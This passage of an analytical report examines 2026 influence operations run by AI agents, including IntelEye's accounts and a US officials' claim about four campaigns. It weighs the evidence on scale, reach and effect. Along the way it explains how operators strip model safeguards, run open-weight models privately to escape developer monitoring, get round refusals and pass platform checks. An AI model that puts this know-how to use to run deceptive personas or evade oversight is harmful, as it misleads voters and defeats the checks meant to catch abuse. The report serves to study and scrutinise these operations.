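IntelEye's founders came from NSO Group. NSO's Pegasus spyware became notorious after reports linked it to human rights abuses, and the US government later blacklisted the company. In the Intercept article *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware*, Gee (2024) described IntelEye as a company that monitors the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with special software. One of IntelEye's founders had told the newspaper Israel Hayom that Shalev Hulio, NSO's former chief executive, was an investor. Another IntelEye official told Gee that Hulio was not a shareholder, but would not clarify further.

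Gee also looked into a case that IntelEye worked on at the Israeli government's request. The company reportedly uncovered identifying information in an investigation of Gaza Now, which had channels on Telegram and WhatsApp, and a suspect's home in Austria was later raided. Israel Hayom wrote that the channels had been shut down and "dramatically impaired", and the founder who spoke to the newspaper had praised the "good people" who helped stop Gaza Now from spreading hatred. Gee found both channels still running, with hundreds of thousands of followers, and Austrian authorities told her they never arrested the suspect.

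This history shows that IntelEye had done intelligence work for a government, so it was not purely a research company, but it doesn't show that a government paid for the 2026 accounts. The Gaza Now case is also a reason to check claims about the company's results, whether they make its work sound effective, as in 2024, or ineffective, as in 2026.

### Research or campaign?

Sellek's explanation makes some technical sense. A company building a tool to detect agents needs examples of accounts it knows are run by agents, and IntelEye had about a thousand. It could have recorded how each agent behaved, how long the account survived and what gave it away. But the company could also learn from the same records how to run a better campaign, and it could sell either product. The software alone would not show which one IntelEye had in mind.

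How the company dealt with the platforms would be more informative. Researchers testing whether Meta or X can catch an agent can't warn the platform beforehand without spoiling the test. They can, however, leave a dated plan with an outside body, such as a university ethics board, and give the platform a list of the accounts afterward. That list would be one of the most useful things to share for a company that wanted to improve detection. Sellek's statement, as The Jerusalem Post quotes it, mentions neither a plan nor a list.

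IntelEye's choice of subject is harder to defend, because the people who read its agents' comments were voters in a real election and had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The agents could have commented on football, or on posts the company had written itself. A political test has one advantage, which is that platforms may watch political comments more closely before an election, so an agent that goes unnoticed among football fans might be detected there.

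Edelson reported that the accounts spread material both for and against Netanyahu. A researcher might do this to get a balanced sample, or hoping that the two sets of comments would cancel out. Influence operators also do it to inflame an argument, and Iran's Storm-2035 took both sides in the 2024 US election.

A hostile post does not necessarily hurt the politician it attacks. In the summer of 2026, an account under the name Daniel Omer appeared to wish Netanyahu the fate of Nicolae Ceausescu, the Romanian dictator whom soldiers shot in 1989. Al-Monitor reported that Netanyahu's supporters circulated the post widely as proof of incitement against him. FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks fake accounts, said the account appeared to be linked to an Iranian influence operation. Counting IntelEye's posts for and against Netanyahu would therefore not show whom they helped.

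Evidence of a client who wanted to influence the election would count heavily against Sellek's explanation. Reporters identified a client for STOIC, the Israeli marketing firm that Meta caught in 2024, but no one has publicly identified one for IntelEye's accounts. Investigators traced the Israeli campaigns in September to private companies, though Anadolu Ajansı's headline attributes that month's campaigns to China, Iran and Israel, which might suggest that the Israeli state was involved.

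The lack of a known client is only weak evidence that there was none. CyberScoop, writing about STOIC, noted that Israel's large market in influence services lets governments distance themselves from the operations they pay for. But a political party would have little reason to pay for posts attacking its own leader, unless it wanted to hide its involvement. If IntelEye had a customer in mind, that customer may have been more interested in a demonstration of the technology than in the election.

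A demonstration can also be a real operation. The Citizen Lab's *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) describes a training programme for government employees in Angola, run by a different Israeli company, BlackCore, that included launching a supervised influence operation. People who came across the trainees' posts would have been misled even though the operation was a training exercise.

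Publishing the results would best support Sellek's version. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* reports a 2025 experiment on how well platforms detect and counter inauthentic engagement. It lists its three authors, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, and Trementum Research, the firm that ran the experiment, so readers know who was responsible and can question the methods. IntelEye's explanation became public when a newspaper asked about the accounts. The company may have planned to publish later, or to keep its results for a commercial product. The latter would still be research, but much less useful to anyone else trying to detect agents.

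On the public evidence, it is reasonable to accept that IntelEye was testing something and to doubt that the test was purely defensive. The word "campaign" may not be fair, because if the company didn't care which way opinion moved, it was hardly running an influence operation. Meta's term, coordinated inauthentic behavior, fits more easily because it doesn't depend on a political aim, and Israelis who argued with these accounts were misled whatever the company's aim was.

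### The police had already warned the industry

In August, weeks before the Times article, Boaz Balat, head of the Israeli police's Investigations and Intelligence Division, wrote to technology companies that specialise in social media promotion. He urged them not to help political parties run improper influence operations, according to Ynetnews' *Israel Police warns tech firms against election influence operations*. He warned that a company could be legally liable if it helped to conceal identities, bypassed restrictions or kept providing a service after serious suspicions arose. It is not known whether IntelEye, which does not describe itself as a promotion firm, received the letter.

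The police had a simpler kind of operation in mind. Earlier that month, FakeReporter had exposed a group of fake profiles that praised a candidate in the primaries of Likud, Netanyahu's party, in Facebook groups for Jerusalem residents. Most of the profiles were new and had AI-generated pictures. When one posted about the candidate, the others immediately agreed. She lost the primary. Anyone reading those posts could see whom they were meant to help, which is not true of IntelEye's posts.

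Even so, the division's list of warning signs covers some of what Sellek described. It includes large numbers of coordinated accounts that misrepresent themselves, and automated political messages that look like independent human activity. It also includes customers who hide their identity or pay through intermediaries, but there is no public evidence of either here. The division cautioned that one sign alone does not necessarily mean a company has broken the rules. As Ynetnews reports it, the list makes no exception for research.

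Neither the police nor Israel's election authorities appear to have responded publicly to the report about IntelEye, and the company seems to have added nothing to Sellek's statement. The company's invoices and its instructions to the agents would probably show what the campaign was for. Sellek's explanation would be more credible if the agents were told to record which accounts the platforms blocked. An instruction to win over undecided voters would be very hard to explain as defensive research.

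## September 2026: each claim of novelty set against the record

By August 2026, influence operations had between them automated almost every stage of a campaign. The Russian bot farm's software opened accounts, Claude decided which strangers' posts an influence-for-hire network should answer, and an Iranian opposition group's shared agent held conversations in a real activist's name. But no public report described a single system that did all of this. If US officials were right about even one of the four campaigns, that campaign went further than any earlier publicly known case.

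The outlets that retold the Times article don't describe every stage, though. Al Bayan lists creating accounts, producing content, publishing it and interacting with other users. Anadolu's version in The Express Tribune adds that the agents coordinated their messages. Neither mentions adjusting the campaign when posts fail or accounts disappear. Agents could do everything on both lists and still post for months without reaching anyone.

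Hackers' agents were already making this kind of adjustment. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. But those agents got clear feedback, since a security product either flags a file or doesn't. An agent that runs fake accounts has to learn from likes and replies, which are often scarce and sometimes fake.

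IntelEye's campaign falls short at the opposite end, because the company bought its accounts. The outlets give almost no detail on how the Chinese campaign or the other Israeli one worked. That leaves the Iranian campaign, which outsiders can compare with Meta's description of what is probably the same network.

### The Iranian campaign and Meta's 35 accounts

| | The officials' Iranian campaign, as other outlets describe it | The Iranian network in Meta's August report |
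|---|---|---|
| Personas | Ordinary Americans in large cities | Activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta |
| Posts | Popular memes and criticism of the Republican Party | Memes, anti-Republican views, and messages about immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict |
| Approaches to public figures | Tagged journalists and politicians | Tagged journalists and politicians and proposed making content together |
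| Followers | Nearly 80,000 in the first half of 2026 | About 79,400 on Instagram |
| Accounts | No separate figure | 35 |
| Part played by AI | Agents ran the accounts | AI generated some of the posts |

These are probably the same network, though this is an inference from the details. Two investigations would be unlikely to arrive independently at such similar follower counts, so the Times may well have taken its figure from Meta. Another Iranian network in Meta's report had about 77,200 Instagram followers, which could also be rounded up to 80,000, but it targeted Azerbaijan.

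The last row is a problem because Meta described a network small enough for one or two people to run and did not say that agents ran it, yet three weeks later officials presented what looks like the same network as a case of agents running a campaign.

The officials may have been counting accounts on other platforms, since the Times article also named X and TikTok. Meta reported activity on other platforms for six of the nine networks in its report, but not for this one. If the figure of nearly 80,000 is Meta's Instagram count, any accounts elsewhere either had few followers or were not counted.

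Unpublished intelligence is a better explanation. US intelligence agencies took part in the investigation alongside technology companies and security researchers, according to The Express Tribune. The officials said that the agents ran on Chinese models, which Meta could hardly have learned from watching accounts log in and post. Somebody must have seen the operators' software or messages, or found traces of the model in the posts. Such traces exposed the network of automatic repliers in 2024, whose accounts published the name of the model they were using. So the officials probably had evidence that Meta either lacked in August or had chosen not to publish.

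The difference could also come from loose wording. Anadolu refers to "AI-generated accounts", which could mean accounts opened and run by agents or accounts with AI-made pictures and posts. A summary of four campaigns may also describe some of them better than others. If agents did everything in the Chinese campaign and only answered comments in the Iranian one, an official could still say that the campaigns used agents at every stage.

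The Iranian case therefore shows that US officials believed agents had run the network. It doesn't give anyone else a way to confirm it.

### How much people still had to do

The retellings don't say how many people the Iranian or Chinese operators employed, how often those people gave instructions, or whether they read posts before the agents published them. The claim that people did little is based on the officials' description.

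Evidence from hacking makes the claim plausible. In the operations Anthropic studied, people typically chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. In one theft, a criminal group collected more than 2,100 sets of login credentials from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all the work.

But posing as an American, unlike stealing data, requires staying believable for months. A romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia is a closer comparison. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted Indonesian men who had clicked on an advertisement, then sent them to Telegram. There, people using ChatGPT kept the conversation going alongside automated messages. Finally, a "mentor", who also used ChatGPT, pressed each man to pay for a series of tasks. Although the scammers had an incentive to save on wages, they still used staff for the stages that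 depended most on trust.

Influence operators have less reason to be careful than scammers do. A scammer who sends a strange reply may lose a victim who was about to pay thousands of dollars, but an influence operator whose agent sends one to a stranger loses very little. An operator content with crude work could let the agents run unsupervised for long periods, which would fit the researchers' judgement that these campaigns were relatively crude. An operator who cares about the political message has more reason to keep people involved, as the Iranian opposition group did when it had a committee approve content.

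### The labour behind 1,000 accounts

The Jerusalem Post reports that officials believe AI took the campaigns beyond the scale that verified human users could achieve organically. Taken literally, this compares fake accounts with real members of the public, and almost any bot farm would exceed that scale. A comparison with paid staff is more useful.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 accounts that each leave five comments a day, and a person needs two minutes to read a post, write a comment and publish it. Each day's 5,000 comments would take about 167 hours of work, or 21 eight-hour shifts. The two minutes is an assumption, and the table shows how much the result depends on it. Every row assumes five comments per account per day.

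| Accounts | What a person does | Minutes per comment | Hours per day | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Writes each comment | 2 | 167 | 21 |
| 1,000 | Approves and posts a chatbot's text | 0.5 | 42 | 5 |
| 1,000 | Checks a persona's history and continues a conversation | 10 | 833 | 104 |
| 35 | Writes each comment | 2 | 6 | Less than 1 |

States have employed far more than 21 people for this work. Swed and Giemza write in *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns* that Russia used hundreds of workers at a troll farm in St Petersburg to run bots and fake accounts during its campaign to influence the 2016 US election. In 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement gave ChatGPT status reports that described 300 operators in a single province. At two minutes per comment, those operators could write 72,000 comments in an eight-hour day. A government could therefore already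 have run a thousand talkative accounts with human operators.

The saving matters more to a small organisation. IntelEye has seven employees and said its agents controlled about 1,000 working accounts. If all seven employees had done nothing but write comments, they could have written about 1,680 a day, or fewer than two per account. Nobody has published how often IntelEye's agents commented, but a company of that size could not have kept so many accounts busy by hand. Edelson likewise writes that foreign campaigns once needed teams of trolls to write texts and manage accounts. The main change may be that such campaigns now cost less, so more organisations can afford to run them.

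Much of that saving predates agents, however, and for single comments an agent saves little more work than a script does. The network that replied to posts during the 2024 US election used a script and a language model to publish more than 130,000 replies in about nine months. At two minutes each, people would have needed more than 540 eight-hour shifts to write them.

Agents would save the most labor on conversations, which take a person the longest because each reply has to fit what the persona has already said. According to the retellings, the agents interacted with other users, but there is no example of a long exchange in them. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the September campaigns did anything that was too expensive before.

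The claim about speed and scale also predates the officials' use of it. In August 2025, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, told reporters that influence operators could now work "at a speed, at a scale that we've never seen before", according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). Nakasone runs the Vanderbilt institute that released the GoLaxy documents. GoLaxy was the article's main example, and researchers had trouble finding its personas on real platforms.

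### Fewer posts from Russian and Chinese accounts

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* found that fake or automated accounts promoting Russia or China on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. If AI were pushing influence operations towards greater volume, the number of posts should have risen. The American company trained machine learning models to identify the accounts, then compared their activity in each of the three years. The number of accounts fluctuated between about 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no major increase.

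The operators seem to have used AI to make their posts more appealing. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among the pro-Russia accounts and doubled among the pro-China ones, although AI made only some of the images. The pro-Russia accounts' median number of languages also rose from two to six, probably with the help of AI translation.

Two Six Technologies concluded that these operators were not widely using agents to create accounts. It suggested that they might lack the skills to do so, or that X's protections might be good enough to prevent it. Many were reusing old accounts. One account, which dated from 2024 and claimed to be American, shared a video smearing Armenia's prime minister during the country's election campaign.

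The evidence for that conclusion is indirect. The number of accounts held steady, so nobody flooded X with new ones, but agents could have replaced some of the people who opened or ran accounts without changing the total. The accounts also began to post more slowly, and more of the pro-Russia ones went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a sleeping person would. Either a careful employee or an agent could have arranged this.

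Kyle Crichton of Georgetown told the Times that agents can blend in with human users. An operator who wanted them to do so might have each one post less, so a fall in volume is compatible with greater use of agents. It still counts somewhat against the claim that speed and scale made the September campaigns new. Al Bayan paraphrases Crichton as saying that agents *can become* this sophisticated, while The Jerusalem Post quotes him as saying that they already "can be fairly sophisticated".

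The study also missed the kind of account the officials described. It covered only X and did not look for Iranian accounts. It excluded short-lived accounts that pushed a single story and "deep cover" accounts that posted about another country's politics without mentioning Russia, Ukraine or China. An Iranian persona that complained about Republicans would have been outside its scope, and a Chinese one might have been too. The models found 83 percent of the relevant accounts on average, and the best-disguised ones may be among those they missed. The findings suggest that the September campaigns were unusual, but they can't show that the officials were wrong about them.

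Researchers disagree about how much harder detection has become. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues that repetition used to expose bot farms and that AI has made this sign less reliable. It cites a study in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* in which AI-written election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of cases. Meta, by contrast, said in August that it could still find networks through their behaviour and technical traces.

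Both can be right, because Meta sees technical evidence unavailable to outside researchers, who usually have to rely on posts and posting times. If agents vary what they post and when, the platforms may still catch them when nobody else can.

### Chinese models on private computers

The claim about open-weight models is stronger as a technical point than as a claim of novelty. The developer of a hosted model can scan each request, close an abuser's account or change the model for everyone at once. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy, because requests never reach the developer, the operator decides whether to install a newer version, and existing copies keep working even if the developer deletes the files from its website.

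Other companies can still interfere. The agents need accounts on Instagram or X, and those platforms can remove the accounts whatever model is behind them. A cloud provider that rents computers to an operator can also shut them down if it learns what they are running. Only an operator with its own hardware avoids this, and it still has to get past the platforms.

Privacy may matter to operators as much as protection from being cut off. Three Iranian groups used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get around Anthropic's block on access to Claude from Iran. They then repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and jobs. Anthropic identified them from those conversations, public sources and the institutional branding on their documents. If the groups had run a model on their own computers, those conversations would have stayed there.

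Developers don't have perfect control over hosted models either. The criminals in one of Anthropic's hacking cases used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. One propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. Monitoring gives developers a chance to notice abuse and makes abuse harder, but it doesn't guarantee that a campaign will stop.

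Influence operators had used open-weight models before September 2026. The 2024 network of repliers switched to Dolphin, which appears to be based on an open-weight model. By late 2025, the Chinese status reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen models on local computers. The officials' new claim was that agents running on such models had carried out a campaign. That claim is narrower than headlines about Chinese AI suggest, but it matters because a developer can't watch an agent on a private server or stop it halfway through.

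A model's country of origin is weak evidence of who is using it. IntelEye, for example, is Israeli and used DeepSeek. Iranian operators could download the same files without Beijing's help, so the use of Chinese models is no evidence that China's government supported the Iranian or Israeli campaigns. US officials also have a political reason to stress where the models came from, since the United States and China compete over AI. Their account of the models' origin may still be accurate, and IntelEye has confirmed that it used a Chinese model in its own campaign.

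### What removing the safeguards changed

The Jerusalem Post describes the safeguards differently from other outlets. It reports that developers altered the models so that the agents could evade safeguards "designed to verify users" and prevent manipulation. Normally a platform verifies users, for example by asking new ones to confirm a phone number. On that reading, the agents got past Instagram's or TikTok's checks. Al Bayan instead refers to protections that should stop an AI system from creating fake accounts. Those protections are part of the model.

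Removing a model's safeguards can stop it from refusing to open a fake account, but the agent still has to get past the platform's checks. If the September agents did open accounts on four platforms, their ability to get past those checks would be more notable than the lack of a refusal. It would not be entirely new, since the Russian bot farm's software had passed X's checks by 2024. But it would be evidence against Two Six Technologies' suggestion that X may be well defended against agents.

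Hosted models already did much of what propagandists wanted, even with safeguards in place. Claude wrote batches of 50 tweets for a Kenyan operator who told it to make them look like spontaneous public comments. A request for a joke about petrol prices in the voice of a Phoenix receptionist looks harmless on its own, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to novelists and advertisers.

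The safeguards worked better against the harshest requests. Claude refused to name real people as militants for the Russian operator in the Central African Republic, and it balked at parts of a defamatory dossier in the Malaysian case. There, the safeguards slowed the work and may have weakened the result, but Anthropic reports that the operators negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same goal.

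Refusals cause more trouble for an operator who uses agents than for a person using a chatbot, who can reword the request. An unattended agent that gets a refusal may stop working or post it under somebody's photograph. Bad Grammar and the network of repliers both published text in which the model identified itself or declined a request, which helped investigators. An operator who wants to leave hundreds of agents unattended therefore has a practical reason to remove the safeguards first, even if most of the posts would never have triggered them.

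Using models with weakened safeguards wasn't new, though it makes the officials' claim easy to believe. The network of repliers had used one such model, Dolphin, in 2024. The outlets don't say whether the operators of the September campaigns altered the models themselves or downloaded versions that others had altered. If they downloaded them, the removal of safeguards is little evidence of how sophisticated the operators were.

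### Who can check

Suppose an agent in Tehran runs the account of Marcy Dolan, the invented receptionist in Phoenix. If the agent uses a hosted model, the model's developer can read its instructions about who Marcy is and what she should promote, perhaps before she posts anything. Anthropic describes its position as "upstream" of social media, and it often can't tell how a campaign performed after it went public. Instagram can see where the account logs in from, which other accounts it resembles and whom it messages, but not the agent's instructions. An intelligence agency with access to the operator's computers could see the instructions, the model and the accounts together, even if the agent ran on a downloaded model.

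Developers see even less when operators divide the work among several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a Russian influence operator who apparently used ChatGPT to write prompts for a different company's video model. Some Chinese-language users used ChatGPT to plan phishing automation that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. An influence operator could plan a campaign with a hosted model and run the agents on an open one. The hosted model's developer would then see only a person asking a chatbot for advice, and its report would make the operation look more dependent on people than it was.

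Companies can fill some of the gaps in what they know by sharing information. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed that year to an operator that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024, and credited Anthropic's published report for the connection. OpenAI later gave Anthropic the tip that led to the Kenyan operator. The investigation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group.

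Intelligence agencies probably have the best evidence about September's campaigns but have shared little of it. In 2024, the FBI and its partners published excerpts of the Russian bot farm's code and explained what its control panel did, so outsiders could judge how much the software had automated. The outlets that retold the Times article mention no comparable document. A list of the accounts, a few of the agents' instructions and the name of the model would let others test most of the claim. The agencies may have good reasons to withhold this, especially if they are still watching the operators' computers, but withholding it also makes any mistake in the claim harder to correct.

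Outside researchers used to do some of this checking. DiResta writes that her team at the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform takedowns between 2019 and 2024. The researchers could follow a network across platforms, which the platforms could not easily do, and sometimes found that the evidence did not support a platform's description. They also examined covert operations by Pentagon-linked contractors, which US officials had little reason to publicise.

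The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, is gone too. During the 2020 election, it sent 15 tips to a research partnership that the Stanford group had started. Thirteen mentioned foreign state media. The researchers passed on only nine to the platforms, which were free to ignore what the partnership sent and sometimes did. Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, has called this "censorship-by-proxy". DiResta, who helped run the partnership, says that none of the tips asked anyone to censor anything. Either way, people outside government examined the government's suspicions before platforms acted on them. In September 2026, the public heard the government's conclusions from anonymous officials, through a newspaper.

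Outside researchers can still do some checking. Meta gives approved researchers data from the networks it removes under its rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior, which it also used against the 35 Iranian accounts. If those accounts are in its archive, researchers could look for replies at all hours, or for personas that brought up small details from conversations weeks earlier. Either would suggest automation, but wouldn't show whether an agent or a script ran the accounts, or which model it used.

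## Reach and effect, up to the elections of autumn 2026

US officials told the Times that the September campaigns used a new method, but did not say they had worked. Investigators can tell what method an operator used from its software. To show that a campaign succeeded, they have to find the people who saw the posts and work out what those people would have thought without seeing them.

### What each measure can show

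Output is whatever an operation publishes. Reach is how many real people saw or followed it, and engagement is what they did in response, such as liking a post or replying to it. Whether an operation changed anyone's opinion is much harder to establish than any of these. The table uses invented numbers for Marcy Dolan, the fictional receptionist in Phoenix.

| Measure | In Marcy's case | Evidence needed | How it can mislead |
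|---|---|---|---|
| Output | She posts 500 comments about her congressman | The posts, or a count of them | Nobody may have read them |
| Reach | 2,000 people see at least one comment | View or follower counts, without fake accounts and repeat views | Operators can buy followers, and one person can view a post several times |
| Engagement | 60 people like a comment or reply | Likes, shares and replies, and a check on who left them | The operation's own accounts may have left them |
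| Changed opinion | Four people think less of the congressman than they otherwise would | A comparison with similar people who never saw her comments | Her followers may have disliked him already |

Platforms hold most of the evidence on reach and engagement, but they usually don't know what their users believed before seeing the posts. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2023), researchers used survey data to look for an effect from Russian accounts that posed as Americans in 2016, and detected none.

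Showing an effect on an election is even harder. Lindsay (2026) writes in *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* that too many things drive voters' behaviour for anyone to isolate the effect of one influence operation. US government investigations have therefore concentrated on how common these operations are and how they work.

### 705,864 tweets

Renée DiResta reads announcements about fake accounts by the rule that "evidence of *effort* is not evidence of *impact*". Her main example is six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 US midterms. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84 percent) got no likes. She recalls that real Americans still overwhelmingly dominated the conversations the networks were trying to enter.

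These figures are good evidence of low engagement but weaker evidence of low reach, because people read many posts without liking them. Replies from the 2024 network, for example, got very few likes, but a typical reply had several dozen views.

The results were also very uneven. The most successful of the 705,864 tweets had 31,303 engagements. If success is partly luck, an operator who publishes ten times as much has ten times as many chances to produce a post that successful, along with several million more posts that get no likes. This is probably the best argument for using agents to post in volume, although more posts also give the platform more to detect.

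DiResta returned to the subject on 5 October 2026, less than three weeks after the Times article, with *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta 2026), which covers both generative and agentic AI. According to its summary, generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether those campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), writing for the research company Graphika in *Cheap Tricks*, recall that researchers had expected AI to bring more sophisticated operations that could deceive audiences, especially around elections. Their own case studies and other research showed that operators were producing material faster and on a larger scale.

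Operators may not know what works either. *From Panic to Policy* (2024) points out that scholars still disagree about whether foreign propaganda is effective, and argues that if researchers can't explain how media changes people's minds, foreign governments probably can't either. This makes it hard for agents to improve a campaign on their own, because they can learn which of Marcy's jokes get likes but can't easily learn which ones changed a vote.

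### Iran's audiences in 2026

Meta called the reach of the Iranian network aimed at Americans "moderate", which is better than most state-backed campaigns have done. Axios noted that such campaigns have typically had low reach and engagement. But the network's followers came mainly for the memes, and people can enjoy a joke about Congress without adopting the poster's politics. To find out whether the network changed opinions, researchers would have to compare its followers with similar people who never saw it, and no one appears to have published such a comparison.

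Other Iranian material reached far more people. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* covers January to June 2026, when Iran suppressed mass protests and then fought the United States and Israel. The company, which sells intelligence on security threats, judged that AI had almost certainly made Iranian operations faster, larger and more effective. It did not think AI had changed Iran's strategy, which was to make up for its military and economic weakness with cheap and deniable methods such as hacking, propaganda and attacks by proxies.

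The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found, in an analysis cited by Recorded Future, that Iranian diplomatic accounts received nearly a billion views and 22 million likes in 50 days, about 30 times their level before the war. Those accounts posted AI-generated memes mocking American leaders. Cyabra, a company that looks for fake accounts, found 47 that together had more than 40 million views. They posted AI-generated scenes of American military funerals, grieving families and soldiers in distress, and hundreds of the videos probably came from only two or three prompts.

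The diplomats' accounts were open about who owned them, so the first figure does not describe an influence operation in the sense used here. The war also makes both figures hard to interpret, because people around the world were looking for news about Iran, and its accounts would have gained viewers even without AI.

The second figure does come from fake accounts, which averaged about 850,000 views each. But a few people could run 47 accounts by hand, and the only use of AI that Cyabra described was to make the videos. Explosive Media, a group that makes Lego-style propaganda videos and whose customers include the Iranian government, needed about 24 hours to produce a two-minute video with AI. Iran's biggest audiences in these months seem to have come from striking videos at a time of intense interest, and an operator can reach such audiences without using agents to run any accounts.

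### Changing the subject

An operation can also have an effect without persuading anyone, by getting people to talk about something they would otherwise have ignored. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, the Clemson researchers who studied the 2024 network of repliers, measured this effect for Storm-1516, a Russian campaign unrelated to Iran's Storm-2035. They explained their results in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026).

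Storm-1516 invented stories that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife had made luxury purchases. It placed each story online, then used social media influencers to spread it among people inclined to believe it. Some of those people then repeated the story without knowing where it came from.

The stories contained words that almost nobody had used about Zelenskyy before, such as "Cartier", which made them easy to count. For each of 11 stories, the researchers measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained the story's distinctive word. The share was close to zero before a story appeared and averaged about 8 percent in the week afterwards. The researchers also tracked the stories in Google searches.

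Eight percent is a lot for a foreign government trying to change the conversation about a wartime leader. But the count includes people who mocked or corrected a story as well as those who believed it, since all of them would write "Cartier". The researchers also chose well-documented stories, and invented stories that nobody repeated are less likely to be documented, so the average for all of Storm-1516's stories could be lower.

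Linvill argued that such talk can matter because politicians may mistake it for public opinion. That is plausible, but researchers can't show it by counting posts. They would need evidence that a politician saw the talk and acted on it.

These results support DiResta's older argument about distribution. Storm-1516 relied on influencers who already had followers, whereas an agent that opens a new account starts with none. Agents could still help by repeating a story after influencers had given it its first audience.

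### Persuasion in conversation

The best evidence that agents could change minds comes from experiments with chatbots. Olejnik writes in *Weaponising AI for political persuasion* that a short conversation with a chatbot can shift voters' preferences more effectively than professional campaign videos, citing experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. He thinks the danger comes from the large number of factual-sounding claims a chatbot can produce, which need not all be accurate, rather than from AI understanding each person's psychology.

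If Olejnik is right, agents have an advantage over earlier bots, because long conversations are the part of an operation that takes the most human labour. Marcy's supply of claims about the congressman would then matter more for persuading the man in Tempe than her dog or her job at the dental surgery, though those details might still help to get him talking.

The main difference between an experiment and a social network is that researchers recruit people who agree to the conversation, while an influence operator has to find strangers who will reply to a fake account and keep reading.

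Even a very persuasive agent achieves little if hardly anyone talks to it, as a rough calculation illustrates. The 2024 network published more than 130,000 replies. At 36 views each, a rough reading of "several dozen", they would have had about 4.7 million views in total. If agents had run the accounts, one view in a thousand had led to a real conversation, and one conversation in 50 had changed somebody's mind, the network would have changed about 94 minds in nine months, spread over several states. Both rates are guesses, and the result would be ten times higher if one view in a hundred led to a conversation.

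Testing this on real voters without telling them would raise the same ethical problem as IntelEye's comments did. Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026), in *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, avoided it by running operations on a synthetic network. Such a simulation can help researchers study how agents behave and how messages might spread, but it can't show whether a real person would change their vote.

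The closest real case is the Iranian opposition group's agent that impersonated a real activist, but Anthropic did not report whether any of the activist's contacts changed their views.

### The US midterms

On 15 October, less than three weeks before the midterms of 3 November, Drozdiak (2026) reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that US officials and researchers feared foreign operators might use tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns for the midterms. This was a new kind of planning that foreign operators had already used elsewhere, but it was not clear that any were using it for the midterms. People familiar with US intelligence told her that Russia had been the most aggressive and that China and Iran were also active. The fear she described was about chatbots helping people plan, not about agents running the accounts.

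In the most prominent case, an account on X posted a video on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Graphika and other researchers linked the video, which was probably AI-generated, to Storm-1516. Jessica Brandt reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account. Such figures often count views, so fewer people may have seen it.

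The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, found that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were also repeating the video's accusation. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention it. Brandt argues that the chatbots had little else to draw on because nobody had yet published an authoritative rebuttal. She was not sure that Storm-1516 had meant to influence the chatbots.

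*The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a coordinated network of fake local news sites across 14 states. Researchers think the network was meant to get AI chatbots to favour certain candidates.

If a fake news site has no human readers but a chatbot repeats its claims to thousands of people, counts of visits and likes will make the operation look like a failure. To measure its reach, researchers would need to know how often the chatbot repeated the claims, and only the company that runs the chatbot has those records.

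No public reports appear to describe AI agents running an influence operation from start to finish in the midterms. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because the election was a month ago and most findings of this kind come out much later. Meta's latest report mostly covered January to June, so anything the company found in the autumn may not appear until 2027.

The government's findings take even longer to come out. In December 2023, US intelligence agencies released a public version of their review of the 2022 midterms. They finished a classified review of the 2024 election in 2025, but its conclusions did not reach the press until September 2026, when *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reported them.

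The word "meddling" in that headline could also mislead. Lindsay separates influence, trying to shape what voters or candidates do, from interference, disrupting the voting or the count. The officials found no evidence that any adversary had successfully interfered in 2024, but they did find that Russia, China and Iran had all run influence campaigns. If they used the words as Lindsay does, their finding doesn't show whether those campaigns changed anyone's mind.

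Fewer people in government were in a position to look for foreign influence operations in 2026. Lindsay writes that the second Trump administration rolled back many of earlier administrations' measures against foreign influence. Three weeks before the vote, officials saw gaps in election communications, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026). Linvill and Warren were still monitoring such operations from Clemson, but outside researchers can rarely tell whether an agent, a script or a person runs an account.

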